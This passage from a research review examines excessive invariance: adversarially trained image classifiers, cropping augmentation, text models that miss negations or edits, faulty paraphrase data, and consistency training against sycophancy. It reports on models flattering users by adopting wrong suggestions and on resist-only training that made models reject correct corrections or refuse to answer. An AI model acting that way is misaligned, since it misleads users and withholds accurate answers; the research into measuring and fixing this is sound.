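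Researchers have since found the same kind of fault outside vision. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that graphs (points joined by links) with different structures could produce identical internal activations in networks that process them. Changes to the training and the architecture reduced the problem.

None of these experiments limits the size of the change, so they don't settle what adversarial training does. It may even reduce this particular fault. Tramèr and colleagues cite work showing that it is hard to find images of different classes that produce nearly the same final-layer values in adversarially trained networks. They observed the opposite in their own work, which examined the label a network chooses when the image changes by a limited amount.

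### Altered digits

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the experiment that Tramèr and colleagues later extended. Both papers use MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It was the only image collection on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes.

The researchers wanted to make small alterations that change which digit a person sees. If the network keeps its old answer, the altered image is called an invariance-based adversarial example. To alter an 8, for example, a program searched the training images of all other digits for the closest match, after trying small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It found the pixels that differed substantially, grouped them into clusters, and tried copying different combinations of clusters into the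 8. An image generator trained on digits then scored the results to find the one that looked most like a real example of the new digit. Successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

A second method blended the whole image towards a digit of another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. None of these methods used the networks being tested.

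Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and agreed almost completely on the untouched ones. Of 100 digits with a few altered pixels, 55 now looked like a different digit to them, and Tramèr and colleagues say that at least 70% of labellers agreed on the new digit in each case. Blending changed the digit people saw in 21 of 100 images at a limit of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, while the hand-made alterations changed it 88% of the time at 0.4. The figure of 55 may be slightly too high, because the counts for the possible outcomes add up to 107 instead of 100. The 2019 paper gives 48, which makes the total 100.

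Using only the digits that had changed for people, Tramèr and colleagues measured how often each network gave the new label.

| Network | Untouched digits | A few pixels changed | All pixels, limit 0.3 | All pixels, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, pixel limit 0.3 | 99% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 99% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
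| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every defended network matched people's labels less often than the undefended one. Binary-ABS shows how this happens. It rounds the pixels, which removes most small changes and makes the network robust, but rounding can also make two images identical when people read one as a 1 and the other as a 4.

These percentages are based on few digits. Only 21 blended digits had changed at the 0.3 limit, so the undefended network's 33% is about seven digits. The choice of undefended network also makes a big difference. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues used one that agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel changes, slightly worse than two of the defended networks. The defended networks' scores on those changes are the same in both papers.

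A further experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is more convincing because it varied only the training. They trained networks of one design with ε between 0 and 0.4, and the networks agreed with people about the altered digits less often as ε rose. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The training also did harm at a size of change where it gave almost no protection. A network trained with ε at 0.2 kept its correct label on only 6% of digits under ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at recognizing when a change of that size had turned one digit into another.

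### A correct proof about the wrong property

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball of allowed changes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes such certificates as sound, meaning that if one is issued, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST for ε = 0.4. On their 100 blended digits at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. People gave 37 of the 100 a different label from the original, so a network that always gave the original label would also have matched them 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, the network matched people's labels 12% of the time, again the same as a network that always gave the original label.

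The proof correctly guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change when an image is altered within a set limit. Tramèr and colleagues found alterations within that limit that change the correct answer, so the classifier's answer should have changed too.

### Overly robust features

A network can ignore the difference between a 3 and a 5 and still label 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to what they call overly robust features, which predict the label well in the collected data and survive large changes but don't determine whether a digit is a 3 or a 5. Their example is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8 and holds up under changes of 0.4. It works because MNIST digits are all centred and straightened. It would presumably be a poor clue across everything people would recognise as an 8.

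They also give a small mathematical model, which in simplified form has two features:

- x₁ is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ is +1 or −1. In the cleaned-up training data it nearly always has the same sign as x₁, but in the wider world it is almost unrelated.

Suppose ε is 0.6 and an input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. An allowed change can lower x₁ to −0.1, which makes the true label negative. Adversarial training still uses the positive label, so it penalizes a classifier that uses x₁ and correctly answers negative. The same change can lower x₂ only to 0.4, which is still positive, so a classifier that uses x₂ alone is nearly perfect in training and testing. But it misses every change to x₁, which determines the true label.

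If the developer knows that x₂ is irrelevant, randomising it in the training data removes the shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

A larger ε also leaves fewer features to use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives this as the reason its medical image classifiers were consistently slightly less accurate when trained with ε at 8/255 than at 4/255.

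### Photographs

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues expected photographs to show the same trade-off once networks became robust enough. Bartoldson and colleagues later tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under attacks kept within the standard limit of 8/255. Their best network correctly labelled 7,371 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 it got wrong and together judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. A picture of a horse, for instance, might now look like some other animal. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

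So even an ε this small can include images of another class, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. But the panel was tiny, and most of the 727 images were unclear rather than clearly something else. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people could tell an image had been altered more than 80% of the time at 8/255, but people can notice an alteration without seeing a different object.

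The CIFAR-10 network changed its answer on these images much as people did, so it was not too invariant, but the benchmark counted these changes as errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce such images, and training then rewards the network for keeping the old label.

### Data augmentation helps on average and hurts some classes

Data augmentation is a gentler way to teach invariance, in which the developer adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops, and keeps the original labels. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with increasingly severe crops, down to 8% of the picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

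Their explanation resembles the ε proof. If a crop removes the evidence for the label, training the network to give that label anyway teaches it something false. How much of an image can safely be removed depends on the class. Existing networks still recognised some classes from 8% of the picture, while for others accuracy began to fall once about half was removed.

For 4.5% of the 1,000 classes, a statistical test at the 95% level ruled out any benefit from cropping. The share was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. But weight decay, which discourages large weights without teaching any particular invariance, had the same kind of effect on 30.3% of classes in ResNet-50. Uneven harm between classes therefore does not prove that a model is too invariant.

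Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, traced much of the damage to the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label even when several would fit, and it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When they accepted any label that human annotators judged correct, the average accuracy loss on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 percentage points to 1, and barn spiders did best under the most severe cropping.

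Some real errors remained. A tight crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel, so a network trained to label that crop "car" will also label pictures of wheels "car". Cropping the images of one class thus reduces accuracy on another. Balestriero and colleagues had tried unsuccessfully to protect the damaged classes by not cropping their images. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for 50 classes, such as "car", that the network had begun to predict for images of other things. Accuracy on the worst-affected classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

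### A test with provable answers

In experiments with images, people have to judge when the right answer has changed. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) avoids this by using a problem with exact answers. Its networks receive points joined by weighted links and must pick the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points.

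A link is left out of the solution only if it has the highest weight on some loop. Attaching a second graph by a single new link creates no loop through the original links, so the same original links stay in the solution. Attaching it by two links creates such a loop, and one original link may drop out. Dong and Qin trained networks to ignore single-link attachments, then tested them on two-link attachments that changed which original links were in the solution. As a further check, they changed a weight inside the original graph so that the solution changed.

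| Training | Wrongly changed an answer (one link) | Reacted to a two-link attachment | Reacted to a changed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Attachments added as labelled examples | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Strong penalty for differing predictions | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered graphs barely changed. The penalty in the last row compares the network's predictions with and without the attachment, much as consistency training compares a clean prompt with a wrapped one. It produced the fewest wrong changes and the largest loss of sensitivity. The networks had become less responsive specifically to attached material, so a tester who only changed costs inside the graph would have found no loss.

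The task doesn't force this trade-off. When Dong and Qin ran the ordinarily trained network separately on each part of the graph that shares no loop with the others, it made no wrong changes and still reacted to 98.1% of the two-link attachments. This remedy requires knowing in advance which parts of the input can affect each other. It also recovered only a fraction of the sensitivity that invariance training had removed. The graphs were small and artificial, and a second type of network gained little invariance from the same training while still losing some sensitivity.

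### From pixels to prompts

The ε proof applies to any set of changes that a model must ignore. In consistency training, these changes are the rephrasings produced by a paraphrase generator or a collection of wrappers. If one rephrasing changes the right answer, a model that answers the original prompt correctly and gives the same answer to every rephrasing must get that one wrong.

Researchers have no agreed measure of distance between texts. They can count inserted or deleted tokens, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* treats such edits as a kind of ball, with the complication that undoing an insertion takes a deletion. But the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, as the swap of "warfarin" for "vitamin D" shows. A developer whose set of rephrasings is too broad therefore has no single ε to reduce and has to check the individual pairs. However, a paraphrase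 generator is at least designed to preserve meaning, unlike a limit on pixel changes, so its sets may contain far fewer mistakes.

The proof about aligned distances limits that hope. If a model can only answer or refuse, a perfect checker of whether two prompts deserve the same treatment could be used to decide every case by comparing each new prompt with one known harmful request. Building the checker is therefore as hard as deciding correctly when to refuse. The argument applies less strictly to open-ended replies, which don't fall into a short list of classes.

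Image networks also undergo harsher training, because adversarial training searches the ball of allowed changes for the worst one at every step. Researchers train text models this way too, but BCT and ACT use wrappers prepared in advance. These methods directly train invariance to fewer changes, and how far it spreads depends on what the model generalises from them.

The jailbreak data described earlier, in which every wrapped prompt had a refusal as its target, plausibly contains a similar overly robust feature. The wrapper corresponds to x₂, because it predicts a refusal however the developer rewords the request inside, and the harmfulness of the request corresponds to x₁.

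## Text models that miss a change of meaning

Like image classifiers, text models can miss a change of meaning, repeating their old answer when a question is edited so that it needs a different one. Most of the evidence comes from models not trained for invariance. There is less evidence that such training makes the mistake more common, and the best of it comes from 2022 experiments on text classifiers much smaller than today's chat models.

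### Missed changes after ordinary training

Early work looked at reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, concluded that the models of the time were "overly stable" when an edit altered the meaning. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, then tested how much of a question such models need. They repeatedly deleted the word that contributed least to the model's answer, for as long as the answer stayed the same. A word's contribution is the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

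g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here y is the model's original answer, f(y | x) is the probability of that answer given the full question x, and x₋ᵢ is the question without its i-th word.

Feng and colleagues gave a model a passage about how the inventor Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor. When they cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, just over two words of a question were enough for the model to keep its answer. People scored 81 out of 100 on the full questions and 32 on the shortened ones.

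This model had to pick a phrase from the passage, so it could not reply that "did" is not a question. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) therefore used full questions and a model that could reply that the passage contains no answer. The model was BERT Large, a widely used text model at the time, trained on data that included unanswerable questions. Their paper, *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, uses "undersensitivity" to mean excessive invariance.

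Welbl and colleagues used a program to replace names in each question with other names. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline", the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%. For 54.7% of the questions it attacked, the program found an altered version to which the model gave the same answer with higher confidence. The researchers inspected 100 of these successful alterations and judged that 84% called for a different answer or none. The 54.7% is a worst case, because the program could try up to 7,680 altered versions of a question and needed only one to succeed. A randomly chosen different question usually changes the model's answer.

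Models can also miss a change of meaning caused by word order. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a collection of such pairs, together with real paraphrases that share most of their words. BERT was trained on Quora Question Pairs, about 400,000 pairs of questions labeled for whether both ask the same thing. It scored over 90% on that dataset but only 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have scored about the same.

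Much of this failure comes from the Quora data. It contains only about 1,000 pairs with identical words, and 80% of them are paraphrases, so shared words were a good clue that two questions meant the same thing. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 of their own pairs to the training data, BERT's score on PAWS rose to 85% and its score on Quora questions did not fall.

### Fickleness and obstinacy

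Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether invariance training makes text models miss more changes of meaning. They call a model fickle if it changes its answer after a harmless word swap, which is a form of undue sensitivity. They call it obstinate if it keeps its answer after a swap that changes the correct answer, which is a form of excessive invariance.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on two tasks. One, MNLI, is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other is to classify whether two Quora questions are duplicates. For invariance training they used SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near-synonyms at every training step and keeps the original label.

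Two searches then tested each model. The first replaced any number of words with synonyms to find a version that changed the model's answer. The second replaced a single word with its antonym to find a version that left the model's answer unchanged. The second search skipped examples where an antonym was unlikely to change the label, such as pairs of questions that already differed in meaning.

Each cell in the table gives the fickleness rate, then the obstinacy rate. A2T is a more conventional kind of adversarial training with synonyms, and the last column gives results for the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose.

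| Task and model | Ordinary training | A2T | SAFER | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% / 57.5% | 21.7% / 56.5% | 10.6% / 63.3% | 25.7% / 34.3% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% / 55.9% | 19.8% / 56.8% | 10.0% / 67.2% | 27.5% / 33.0% |
| Quora, BERT | 21.2% / 44.9% | 14.7% / 36.3% | 4.8% / 50.1% | 15.7% / 16.2% |
| Quora, RoBERTa | 18.9% / 40.5% | 13.0% / 42.4% | 4.9% / 46.1% | 16.9% / 13.0% |

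SAFER lowered fickleness (changing the answer when the meaning stays the same) by 14 to 26 percentage points, but raised obstinacy (keeping the answer when the meaning changes) by 5 to 11. Accuracy on unaltered examples moved by less than 2 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the rise in obstinacy. That rise was fairly small compared with the 41–57% obstinacy already present after ordinary training.

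The trade-off also depends on the method and the type of edit. A2T reduced fickleness in all four cases, but it barely changed obstinacy in three of them and lowered it in the fourth. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, SAFER made the models more obstinate on the Quora task but had no significant effect on MNLI. The effect was larger with smaller training batches (fewer examples per update), which they suggest may be due to overfitting on the synonym swaps.

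Chen and colleagues' measure of obstinacy has a weakness, because an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. In their example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still implies an outdoor activity if "great" becomes "bad", yet a model that correctly keeps its answer counts as obstinate. SAFER makes models steadier in general, so part of the measured rise in obstinacy may come from cases where the model was right to keep its answer. Chen and colleagues relied on automatic swaps, unlike Tramèr and colleagues, who had people label their altered digits.

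Their explanation, as in the ε proof, is that some of the changes the model must ignore alter the label. This is plausible because they chose as synonyms each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors (lists of numbers that lie close together for words used in similar contexts). Words with similar uses can have different meanings, and Welbl and colleagues point out that such vectors cluster countries together. If "Portugal" counts as a synonym for "Spain", SAFER trains the model to ignore which country a sentence is about.

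The proposed remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of swap. For each training example x, the developer makes a version x_f with synonyms and a version x_o with an antonym. The usual loss for wrong labels stays, and the better of two variants adds a weighted second loss:

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero only when the antonym version is at least m further from the original than the synonym version is. If a model represents all three texts identically, both distances are zero and the loss is m, so this degenerate solution no longer minimizes the loss.

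This loss reduced both fickleness and obstinacy below their levels under ordinary training, but it protected against synonym swaps less well than SAFER. For BERT on MNLI, fickleness was 25.7% with this loss and 10.6% with SAFER. The balanced models were also trained on the kind of antonym swap used in the test, so their scores don't show whether they would detect a changed number or a missing condition.

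### Why some augmentation has the opposite effect

Welbl and colleagues found that data augmentation reduced undersensitivity. They altered the question and changed the label to "no answer", which taught the model to notice changes. SAFER also alters the text but keeps the old label, which is why the two results seem to contradict each other.

Adding randomly altered questions to the training data cut the undersensitivity rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, while adding questions that a search had found to fool the model cut it to 28.3%. On names that had not appeared in training, the rates were 20.7% and 23.8%, compared with 51.7% for the original model.

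Part of this gain may come from the model returning "no answer" more often. After random augmentation, the share of exactly correct replies rose from 76.0% to 80.7% on unanswerable questions but fell from 70.1% to 66.1% on answerable ones. A further experiment suggests that the model also made better use of the wording of questions. The researchers trained a smaller BERT on passages that each contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number, and tested it on passages with several. Augmentation raised its share of exactly correct numerical answers from 38.7% to 48.7%. The task was to pick the right number from several, so returning "no answer" more often would not have helped.

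### How paraphrase data go wrong

A developer who trains a model for consistency on paraphrases assumes that both versions of a prompt deserve the same reply. A paraphrase generator can break this assumption by dropping one small word or phrase, as in these invented examples.

| Original prompt | Faulty paraphrase | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin if my doctor has agreed? | Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | A condition |
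| Which painkillers should I not take with warfarin? | Which painkillers should I take with warfarin? | A negation |
| Is it safe to take four of these tablets at once? | Is it safe to take these tablets? | A quantity |
| Could this rash be an allergy? | Is this rash an allergy? | A hedge |

BCT trains the model to answer the paraphrase with its reply to the original prompt. The pair in the first row would therefore teach the model to ignore the change of meaning that the generator missed, and to say yes to someone whose doctor has not agreed.

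Real losses of meaning can be subtler. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options of multiple-choice questions and had people check a sample. One question asked which two terms describe weather, and the rewording changed one option from "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The new option had the same content but no longer consisted of two terms.

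Zhang and colleagues translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, kept results that shared most of their words with the original, and asked five people whether each pair were paraphrases. Of 26,897 pairs, 1,376 (5.1%) were not. Newer generators may do better. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that some large models preserve meaning well when simply asked to paraphrase, but that several generators with more varied wording did so less reliably. A developer who wants varied rephrasings may therefore get more that change the meaning.

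At 5.1%, a set of 10,000 prompts with one paraphrase each would contain about 510 faulty pairs. With five paraphrases per prompt, and errors that occur independently, the share of prompts with at least one faulty paraphrase would be

1 − 0.949⁵ ≈ 0.23

or nearly one in four.

Even a few faulty pairs can account for much of the loss. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions, 949 sound and 51 faulty, and the model might give the right answer to every paraphrase with probability 0.95. On a sound pair the target is the right answer, so the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. On a faulty pair the target is the wrong answer, which the model gives a probability of 0.05, so the loss is about 3.0. The sound pairs contribute about 49 to the total loss and the faulty pairs about 153. Three quarters of the loss comes from 5% of the pairs, and training can lower it by making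 the model unlearn distinctions that it makes correctly. The data contain no pairs whose two questions have different targets, which would counter this effect.

Some researchers try to prevent such errors through the instructions they give the generator. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked for paraphrases that preserve the meaning and avoid negations, and then checked the results. That is sensible for a test, but a training set built this way would give a model little practice with negated wording.

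### Current models and edited questions

Much larger models still miss changes of meaning, especially negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added "not" or a similar expression to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would then be a correct answer. The results cover only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%, while the six open models ranged from 29% to 63%. Models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident in it.

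People rarely ask such questions, and a model might read the "not" as a mistake. Like paraphrases, the edits also needed checking. An AI judge rejected 17% of the questions generated by rules, often because "never" had introduced a reference to time.

Negation does affect the models' internal processing. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that "not" shifts the probabilities of answers in the right direction, but often too little to change the output. Yoon and colleagues found the same in Gemma 3 12B. One of its attention heads, which are components that gather information from earlier words, supports the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". Negation cut the share of attention on those words from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the answer. The text models still retain information about the negation, whereas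 the image network that rounds pixels erases the difference between two digits.

Training can make a model more likely to change its answer when a question is negated, but the model may learn to give the same new answer to many questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions, Gemma changed its answer 97% of the time, up from 58%, on the kind of question used in training. But within a typical category of answers, such as cities, about 92% of its replies were identical. Yoon and colleagues instead amplified the shift that negation already caused in the model, more strongly where the model had been confident. Gemma then changed its answer almost as often, and its answers varied. On five other sets of questions, the rate rose from 47% to 85%.

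Models also mishandle negation in moral judgements. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) found that open models endorsed an action 29% of the time when asked whether someone should do it. When the statement was that the person should not do it, the models disagreed 80% of the time, which counts as endorsing the action. A model that ignored "not" would reject both statements equally often, so it would disagree with the second 71% of the time. The observed 80% is close to this, but a general tendency to disagree could also contribute. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) therefore uses a signed measure to distinguish models that overlook negation from models that change their stance too readily because they tend to agree.

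*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 edited variants that resemble the originals but have different solutions. The leading models solved almost all of the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and the older GPT-4o 29.5%. Reasoning before answering seems to help, although o3 and GPT-4o differ in other ways too.

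*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and on versions edited to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the edited versions. People did better on the edited versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. The models answered without extended reasoning, so their scores may understate what they can do.

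Memorisation explains part of this gap. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they reproduced more closely, but less likely to solve edited versions of those riddles. A model can therefore overlook an edit because it has seen the original many times, even without training on rephrasings.

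Medicine has similar tests. *MedEinst* (2026) changes one item in a patient's history, for example from a past collapsed lung to a past blood clot in a deep vein, so that the same symptoms point to a different diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to write such edits. Each edit had to be small and plausible, and had to make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 57% of the failures, the change was plausible but did not move the answer far enough. Meaning-changing pairs generated by models would therefore need close checking.

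None of these tests isolates consistency training as the cause of the missed changes, because they use finished models that have gone through many kinds of training, and some later training may help. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a 2023 comparison of older models found that larger ones overlooked negation at least as often as smaller ones, and that only instruction fine-tuning reduced the problem. *RoParQ* (2025) fine-tunes models to handle paraphrased questions alike, but it measures success by how little accuracy varies between wordings of the same question, which can't reveal a missed change of meaning. For chat models, the closest to a before-and-after test is the small one by Chua and colleagues, in which BCT made the model worse at tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes.

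## When the ignored context was evidence

A paraphrase of a question carries no new information about the answer, but a user's opinion may. If a pharmacist asks about two drugs and adds that they think the combination is safe, the remark is some evidence that it is. A model trained to answer as if the remark were absent loses that evidence. The argument for training it this way has three steps:

1. A user's belief doesn't change which answer is true.
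2. So the belief tells the model nothing about which answer is true.
3. So the model's answer to the clean prompt is also the best answer to the wrapped prompt.

The first step is right for factual questions, but not for questions about the user, such as which of two films they would enjoy. The second doesn't follow from the first, because something can be evidence of a fact without affecting it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. The third step fails whenever the model's answer is wrong and the user's is right. Before consistency training, the models that Irpan and colleagues studied got between 10% and 39% of plain questions wrong, which left many errors that a user could have corrected.

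Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy as a response to user beliefs that may be irrelevant to the task. But their formula does not test for irrelevance, so it also penalises a model for changing its answer in response to a well-informed user.

### How far an opinion should move an answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%. A user then says B. If r is the share of such questions that the user gets right, Bayes' rule gives

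new odds of B = old odds of B × r / (1 − r)

The old odds of B are 40 to 60. For a user who is right 90% of the time, the last factor is 9, so the new odds are 6 to 1 and the probability of B rises to about 86%. For a user who is right half the time, the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. The table adds two less reliable users and a second model that initially assigns a much higher probability to A.

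| The user is right | B after the remark, if it started at 40% | B after the remark, if it started at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 86% | 32% |
| 70% | 61% | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 30% | 22% | 2% |

Full invariance is correct only in the 50% row. The surer model should still answer A in every row, but its confidence should usually rise or fall. Training a model to match its clean-prompt probabilities penalises even this change.

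The 50% figure depends on there being only two answers. On a four-option question, a user who is right half the time does much better than chance. If their mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, their remark should raise the probability of B from 40% to 67%. The calculation also assumes that the user doesn't share the model's sources of error. Someone who repeats a popular misconception that the model has also learned adds little evidence.

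A model rarely knows r, so Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging whether a change of answer was warranted. They also argue that the standard should depend on the support available when the model answers, because the model can't know then whether the suggestion is right.

### Pairs in which the user is always wrong

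In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy training data, the user's suggestion is always wrong, so r is zero and the suggestion rules out an option. BCT doesn't directly teach the model to use the suggestion this way, because its targets are the model's replies to clean prompts. But a model that avoided whatever the user suggested, and otherwise answered normally, would match nearly all the targets. It would miss only those where the model makes the user's mistake even on the clean prompt.

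Chua and colleagues chose the suggested options at random, so ignoring the user's suggestion is right for their data but wrong when users know something about the answer.

A model could learn any of three rules from sycophancy training, and they differ mainly when the user is right.

| Rule | User wrong, model right on its own | User right, model wrong on its own | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suggestion | Right | Wrong | Right |
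| Avoid the suggested answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Weigh the suggestion | Usually right | Often right | Right |

Irpan et al., Chua et al. and Han et al. all measured sycophancy using only wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from their scores which rule the models learned. The evidence on over-correction comes from other kinds of training and from direct changes to a model's internals.

### Models that reject correct corrections

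The clearest comparison is by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply on whether it was correct and whether it led to correct answers later in the debate. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using only examples of resisting wrong arguments for one version and a balanced mix of resisting wrong arguments and accepting right ones for another.

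In half of the test dialogues, the model had given a correct answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model was wrong and the other speaker was right. The table gives accuracy on each half.

| Model | Training | Model right, speaker wrong | Model wrong, speaker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
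| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training cut the acceptance of correct arguments by about 40 percentage points or more in all three models. In the two smaller models, this loss came with a real gain in resistance. The largest model got worse on both measures, partly because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer.

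A standard sycophancy test would have missed this. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to the untrained 70B model, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only version fell by just 0.4 points, which is excellent in isolation, but it started at only 43.9%. The balanced version scored about 73% both before and after.

The researchers could also predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. In terms of the formula above, the model had learned to use its old odds but had no estimate of r. It could hardly have learned to estimate r from the training data, since the speakers were always two language models of similar size.

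Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, found a similar fault in fine-tuning that teaches models to disagree with false claims. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a remark in which the user gave the correct answer but said they were not sure. The fine-tuned models accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of these corrections. They report no figure for the original models without special prompting. The nearest comparison is the original models prompted to think step by step, which accepted 60.9–75.2%.

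That comparison makes step-by-step prompting look better than it is, because those models accepted almost anything the user suggested. When the user was wrong, they gave the right answer less than 10% of the time, compared with 20–24% for the fine-tuned models. Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. By the standard of Shapira and colleagues, a hesitant remark from an unknown person doesn't always justify a new answer, even when the remark is correct.

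Beigi and colleagues' own method did better both when the user was right and when the user was wrong. It searches for lines of reasoning that reduce uncertainty about the correct answer, then rewards the model for producing them. The trained models accepted 64.8–79.6% of correct suggestions and gave the right answer 42.6–50.3% of the time when the user was wrong. Reducing sycophancy therefore doesn't have to make a model reject corrections, at least when the developer has correct answers to train on.

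A model may also start disagreeing with things it knows. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed the average difference between Llama-3-8B's activations when it disagreed with users and when it agreed, then added that difference to its activations as it wrote replies. Where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, such as that cats are better than dogs and the reverse, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. A test with only false statements would have shown no harm, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. Because the study steered a model that was already trained, it shows that reducing sycophancy can also reduce agreement with true statements, but not how often training does this.

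### Ignoring users and ignoring better sources

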